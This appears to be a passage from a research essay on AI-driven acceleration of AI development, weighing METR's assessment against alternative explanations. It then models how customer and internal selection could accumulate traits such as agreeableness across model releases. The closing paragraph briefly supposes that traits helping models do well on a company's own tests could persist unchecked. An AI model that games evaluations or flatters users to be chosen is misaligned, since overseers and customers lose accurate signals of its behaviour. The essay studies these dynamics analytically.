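METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that AI design is getting faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked at internal data on released and unreleased models. A small team spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from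 AI, though it thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the benchmark analysis, and only 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's overall range as about 1.3 to 3, with March 2024 to October 2025 as the comparison period. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

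*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread by a pseudonymous blogger, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, rather than the industry's frontier speeding up twice. On this reading, METR may have observed the benefits of training models to reason, which reached Anthropic later than OpenAI.

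The two accounts can both be right about how the acceleration began, since METR also thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. They differ about why it has continued. METR had access to evidence that nostalgebraist did not, which is a reason to give its view more weight, but most of that evidence isn't public. More recent scores are consistent with continued acceleration but don't show what caused it. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index, five points above the previous record and about six above the trend. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is one data point.

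Either explanation makes selection among releases relatively less important for capability. If a company improves its models by 28 points a year instead of 14, the 4.8 points that customers could have added by all choosing the best model equal only two months of improvement.

### Can selection accumulate before redesign overwrites it?

A leading model rarely stays ahead for long. Epoch AI's list includes 13 record-holders from September 2024 to June 2026, on average 53 days apart and never more than 104. If a leader with 20% of the market doubled the ratio of its share to its rivals' combined share in two months, it would have 33% by the time a better model appeared. Its incidental habits would have spread too, but the next leader might have different ones.

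Companies and their training recipes have kept the lead for longer than individual models. Ten of the 13 record-holders came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. If successive OpenAI models shared a habit because they shared training data, that habit could have benefited each time one of them took the lead. But the model that leads on benchmarks may not have the most users, so the list shows only that an advantage can outlast a model.

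Whether selection accumulates depends on how much of its effect survives each redesign. Suppose customers' choices make the average model 1 point more agreeable in every release cycle, and successors keep a fraction h of all the agreeableness gained so far. After many cycles, the total approaches

1 + h + h² + h³ + … = 1 / (1 − h)

If successors keep 90%, the total approaches 10 points and passes 7 within two years. If they keep half, it never exceeds 2. If developers reset the trait with every release, it never exceeds 1, no matter how long customers prefer agreeable models.

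For capability, a redesign usually replaces whatever selection achieved with something better. For other traits, h could be high if developers reuse the same ratings and training data, or train a new model on an old one's answers. The effects of selection on releases would therefore accumulate most easily in traits that customers respond to but developers don't deliberately change. There may be few such traits, since companies study what their customers like. A company that notices such a preference can train for the trait and spread it much faster than selection would have, or remove it just as quickly if it objects.

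Selection on prompts, by contrast, can finish before the next model arrives. At ten minutes per generation, almost 9,000 generations fit into two months. A new model then changes the environment, and a prompt that suited the old model may suit the new one less well. Some improvements carry over, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved code did when researchers gave it a different model. But some of the selection may have to happen again after every release.

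### What would faster AI-led research change?

If companies released models every month instead of every two, with the same amount of redesign in each, a model with a twofold advantage would need 13 months to replace its rivals instead of 26. Designed improvement would also happen twice as fast, so selection would be no faster relative to design. If companies still released models every two months but changed them twice as much each time, design would become faster relative to selection, and successors would probably resemble their predecessors less.

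Customers might not make decisions more often even if releases became more frequent. A bank that reviews its AI contracts once a year currently makes one decision for about every six releases, and would make one for every twelve if releases became monthly. Selection by such customers would be as fast in years but half as strong per generation, and developers would have twice as many chances to undo it.

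More of the selection could then move inside companies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers for models to improve twice as fast. Some progress comes from using more computing power for training, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, and the computing power doesn't increase to match, labour must become about four to nine times as productive. Cotra suggests about tenfold, with wide uncertainty, to allow for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelvefold.

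If Cotra is right, ideas are multiplying faster than the computing power needed to test them. Companies would then have to reject a larger share of their ideas or test them on smaller models. Selection among training recipes would become stricter and more dependent on whether early tests predict what a full-sized model will do. Companies would also have a reason to let AI systems screen more of the proposals, since people could not read them all.

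Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz also points out that companies already have more powerful models than the ones they sell. If those models help design several successors before the company releases one, a trait that helps models do well on the company's tests could persist through several generations before any customer could reject it.
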